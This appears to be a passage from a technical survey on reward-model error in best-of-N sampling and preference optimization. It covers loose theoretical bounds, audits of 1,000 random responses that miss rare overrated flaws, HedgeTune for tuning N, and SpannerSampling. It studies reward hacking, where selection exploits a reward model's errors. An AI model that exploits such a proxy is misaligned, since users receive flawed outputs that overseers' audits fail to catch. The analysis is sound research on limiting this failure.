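Reward-model benchmarks measure something close to pairwise error. They typically pair a preferred response with one or more rejected ones and count how often the reward model scores the preferred one highest. The responses often come from models other than the one the user wants to steer, so the result may not apply to that model.

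Label noise also distorts the count. Two annotators who each independently misjudge 20% of pairs agree 68% of the time, the lower of the two agreement rates cited in the opening section. A reward model that matches one such annotator on 71% of pairs is then wrong about 15% of them, not 29%. Even a 15% error rate is too high for the win-rate bound to be useful. If we ignore the unknown constant, the bound's over-optimization term is 0.28·N, which exceeds 1 at N = 4. Best-of-4 may still work well with such a reward model, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

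Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a reward model ranks the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to best-of-N. A reward model that put the worst 0.1% of responses at the top, but otherwise ranked every pair correctly, would still get 99.8% of random pairs right.

### Ranges, constants and worst cases

The reward range R_max is 1 when answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A learned reward model has no natural range, and rescaling its scores to between 0 and 1 does not put the true reward on the same scale.

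The unspecified constants are a bigger obstacle. The best-of-N theorem of Huang and colleagues applies once N exceeds an unspecified multiple of C·log(R_max/ε). For C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 74 draws if the multiple is 1 and 740 if it is 10. The bound on the gap has another unspecified constant. Such theorems show how the gap changes with N, C and ε, but they do not give a figure that a developer could promise to users.

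Hsu and colleagues state their bound with explicit constants, but it is very loose. One of its terms is √(C − 1) times the sum of ε and the root-mean-square score. With C = 16 and a root-mean-square score of 0.5, this term is at least 1.9, even for a perfect reward model. The bound then subtracts a gain in score of at most 0.75, so the total stays above 1. The bound can still help compare selection rules, because the √(C − 1) term is the same for all of them.

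A lower bound can't be used to predict a given system's loss either, because it describes a worst case. Suppose a reward model scores every response 0.1 too high. Then ε = 0.1, and for C = 16 the lower bound ¼·√(C·ε²) is 0.1. But this error doesn't change how responses rank, so it causes no loss for best-of-N. Finding a particular system's loss requires checking its outputs.

### An audit that misses the error

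A developer who checks 1,000 random responses for errors may miss the flaw in the reward model described earlier, which ranks the worst 0.1% of responses highest. With probability 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%, the sample contains none of these flawed responses, and the measured error is zero. Best-of-1,000 also draws 1,000 responses, so with probability 63% it draws at least one flawed response and returns one. If flawed responses are equally common on every prompt, users receive one for 63% of their prompts.

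| Probability of the flawed type | Check of 1,000 responses misses it | Best-of-16 returns it | Best-of-1,000 returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.16% | 9.5% |

If the reward model overrates the flawed responses by the full range of 1, the true ε is about 0.03, and the over-optimization term √(N·ε²) reaches 1 at N = 1,000. The developer could have used the theorem to foresee this problem, but only with the correct ε.

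If the developer checks n responses and finds none flawed, they can be 95% confident that the flawed type has a probability below about 3/n. To keep the rate of flawed outputs from best-of-N below 1%, they therefore need to check about 300·N responses, which is 4,800 for best-of-16 and 300,000 for best-of-1,000.

Checking the responses that best-of-N selects takes far fewer human judgments. A person who reads the best-of-1,000 output for each of five different prompts has a 0.37^5, or 0.7%, chance of seeing no response of the flawed type. The program still has to generate and score 5,000 responses.

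The flawed type may also be concentrated on a few prompts. If it makes up 1% of responses on a tenth of prompts and never occurs elsewhere, its average probability is still 0.1%. Checking one response to each of 1,000 random prompts again misses it 37% of the time, but best-of-1,000 now returns it on about 10% of prompts instead of 63%. Checking the selected outputs for five random prompts would miss it 59% of the time. The developer should therefore check outputs for many different prompts.

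### Choosing N from data

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use checked responses to choose N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both a reward-model score and a true score. It replaces each reward-model score with its rank u, from 0 to 1, and estimates the average true reward r*(u) at each rank. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

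f(N) = ∫ r*(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, integrated from 0 to 1.

HedgeTune finds the N at which the derivative of f is zero. Suppose true reward equals rank for the lower 99% of responses and is zero for the top 1%. Then f(N) = N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1), which rises from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.81 at N = 9 or 10 and falls to 0.36 at N = 100.

For soft best-of-N with a fixed number of candidates, the algorithm tunes the strength of the exponential weights instead. The strength is best when rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses the method returns. Stronger weights would help if the correlation is still positive and do harm if it is negative.

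Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which samples one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean μ, and returns the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, as ranks are, its KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same expected score by at most 0.007 nats. A user can therefore stay close to the optimal trade-off between rank and divergence at every strength of optimisation by varying only μ.

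HedgeTune relies on a theorem that f either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state it for every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. If responses that rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999 are good and all others are worthless, f rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A search for a zero derivative could then stop at the worst N. The theorem does hold if r*(u) changes direction at most once. A user who doubts that r*(u) meets this condition can compute f for every N and choose the N that gives the highest value.

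The number of true scores limits how large an N the method can assess. With 1,000 scored responses, the top-ranked one determines 63% of the estimate for best-of-1,000, so the estimate looks excellent if that one response happens to be good. Tuning therefore has the same weakness as a random audit.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a more compute-intensive reward model as the source of true scores. This makes the scores practical to obtain, but the tuned N then protects only against errors that this source does not share with the reward model used in decoding.

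They first tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after making the reward model wrong about its top-scoring responses. Even when the errors were confined to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around 50 candidates onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter reward models on the preferences of a larger one that defined the true reward. Where true reward declined, a suitable N or temperature avoided the decline. When the small model consistently disagreed with the large one, it was best not to steer at all. This test used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total, all with true scores. That is far more than people could label.

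The calibration gives one setting for all prompts, but the best N can vary a lot between them. When C = 4, the formula for balancing the two losses of best-of-N gives about 20 draws for a prompt with ε = 0.1 and about 900 for one with ε = 0.001. With 900 draws, the over-optimization bound for the first prompt is 3, and 20 draws are too few for the theorem to apply to the second.

Best-of-Tails adapts to each prompt without true scores, but a user first needs a batch of typical prompts to set κ₀. In their tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Hsu and colleagues set it to the median tail estimate across prompts.

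### The same limit applies to training

The limit of √(C·ε²) applies to training as well as to methods that leave the weights unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that χ² preference optimization, a training method that three of them published with others in 2024, attains the same rate.

The DPO derivation carries over to a χ² penalty, provided the KL penalty stays in place as well. With both penalties at weight β, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

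r(x,y) = β·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels as it does in DPO, so training can fit the policy directly to human choices. The new term, the plain ratio, discourages extreme changes. If the policy makes a response 100 times as likely, the implied reward is 4.6·β in DPO but 104.6·β here, up to the constant. The KL penalty is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the formula doesn't hold for those.

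The example with 16 equally likely groups also applies to training, because a training algorithm given only identical scores produces the same policy whichever group is better. But pessimistic decoding needs on the order of √C/ε draws for every prompt, whereas training has to find weights that represent the target policy and then needs one draw per prompt.

New labels can overcome the limit. Labelling one response from each group with its exact true reward, sixteen labels in all, would identify the better group and reduce the loss to zero.

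### A separation in favour of inference-time exploration

An algorithm that can query true rewards as it runs must choose which responses to query. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this problem in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* and find an advantage for methods that use extra computation at inference time. They count true-reward queries and sampled responses separately.

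Their model describes each prompt and response by d numerical features φ(x,y) and considers policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ is a weighted sum of the features. This corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a language model. They assume that the best policy for the KL-regularized objective has this form. The algorithm sees the features of a response only after sampling it. It must find a policy whose objective is within a chosen distance of the maximum.

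The first result applies to both training and decoding. Let C_∞ again be the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, now over all prompts. If there are at least 1/β³ features and rewards lie between 0 and 1, every algorithm must in the worst case sample on the order of C_∞ or exp(1/(2β)) responses, whichever is smaller, unless it requests about as many rewards as there are possible responses. In the hard case, only one response has a high reward, and the algorithm must either sample from the reference model until that response appears or search an enormous space of weights θ. Good coverage therefore reduces computation during training as well as decoding.

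No existing method keeps both the number of reward evaluations and the amount of computation low. Online DPO samples from its current policy and evaluates the reward of every sample, so it may need on the order of C_∞ evaluations. A variant called XPO adds an exploration bonus and needs only about d²/ε² evaluations, where ε is the target accuracy, but nobody knows how to carry out its optimization efficiently.

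Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which keeps both costs polynomial:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the reference model. Ask for their rewards only if the difference between their features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered well.
2. Fit θ to all the rewards collected so far.
3. Use rejection sampling from the reference model to draw a response from the distribution tilted by the fitted reward. Treat the reward difference as zero wherever the features are poorly covered.
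4. Ask for the reward of this response and of an ordinary draw, then return to step 2.

The number of uncovered directions depends on d, not on the number of responses, so the first step can examine many draws while querying few rewards. Setting poorly covered differences to zero keeps rejection sampling to roughly C_∞ draws per response.

Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it requests rewards only for responses drawn from some policy π_θ, and for every response it draws for this purpose. Proper algorithms include online DPO, XPO and any other method that explores with policies found by minimizing a training loss. SpannerSampling uses a polynomial number of rewards and runs in polynomial time, where "polynomial" allows powers of exp(1/β). No proper algorithm can do both if the randomized exponential time hypothesis holds. This unproven but widely used conjecture says that certain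 logic problems take exponential time even for randomized algorithms. The proof encodes such a problem in the features, so that almost every policy π_θ produces a useless response nearly all the time, and finding one that doesn't requires solving the logic problem. SpannerSampling avoids this by sampling from the reference model and choosing which responses to request rewards for.

This result separates two ways of collecting rewards, and it doesn't show that steering a finished model beats fine-tuning it. The restriction applies only to the policies used for exploration, so a proper algorithm may output any policy at the end. A developer could also collect rewards with SpannerSampling and then fine-tune a model on them, which might be worthwhile because the policy that SpannerSampling returns still needs about C_∞ draws for every response.

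Polynomial time can also be very long. With 100 features, β = 0.1, a target accuracy of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires about a million true rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. For C_∞ = 1,000, it allows up to 10^17 sampled responses. Foster and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved. The separation is also a worst-case result, and the features of a real language model need not encode a hard logic problem.

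A token-by-token version can replace C_∞ with the largest ratio for any single token, which can be exponentially smaller. It requires the best policy's next-token probabilities to have the same form, with a weighted sum of features at each token. In effect, the soft value must be a weighted sum of known features, up to a term that is the same for every candidate token. Even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the soft value may not be, because it also depends on text not yet written. Foster and colleagues describe this version as a proof of concept.

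### What single-prompt analyses leave out

Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block analyse one prompt at a time. Averaging their bounds over prompts is valid, but it treats each prompt as a separate problem. A fine-tuned model can apply what it learns from some prompts to others, while best-of-N carries nothing over between prompts. Foster and colleagues include this effect, since their algorithm learns one θ for all prompts. But they assume that the features make a single θ correct for every prompt, and both of their lower bounds use only one prompt.

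Keeping the reward model fixed also rules out retraining it, as described earlier, on new human judgments of the current method's responses. Such retraining can help because, as in the audit example, a few labels on selected responses can reveal an error that 1,000 labels on random responses miss.

Developers can also update the reference model. Suppose good responses make up 1% of its output and flawed ones 0.1%, and the reward model ranks the flawed ones first and the good ones second. A model trained to imitate best-of-10 perfectly would write good responses 9.5% of the time, so C would fall from 100 to about 10.5. But it would also write flawed responses 1% of the time, which would raise the squared error about tenfold. The product C·ε² would hardly change, so the update would reduce the number of samples needed to find a good response without improving the guarantee. Improving the guarantee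 would also require new labels.

Finally, ε can be small on the prompts used to train the reward model and large on others. If a reward model was trained on everyday conversation, an audit on everyday conversation is weak evidence of how accurately it scores answers to legal questions. Best-of-N uses the reward model on every new prompt, including unfamiliar ones, and favours responses that the reward model overrates. A fine-tuned model does not use the reward model after training, but its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts depends on how the training generalizes, which none of these bounds describe for real language models.
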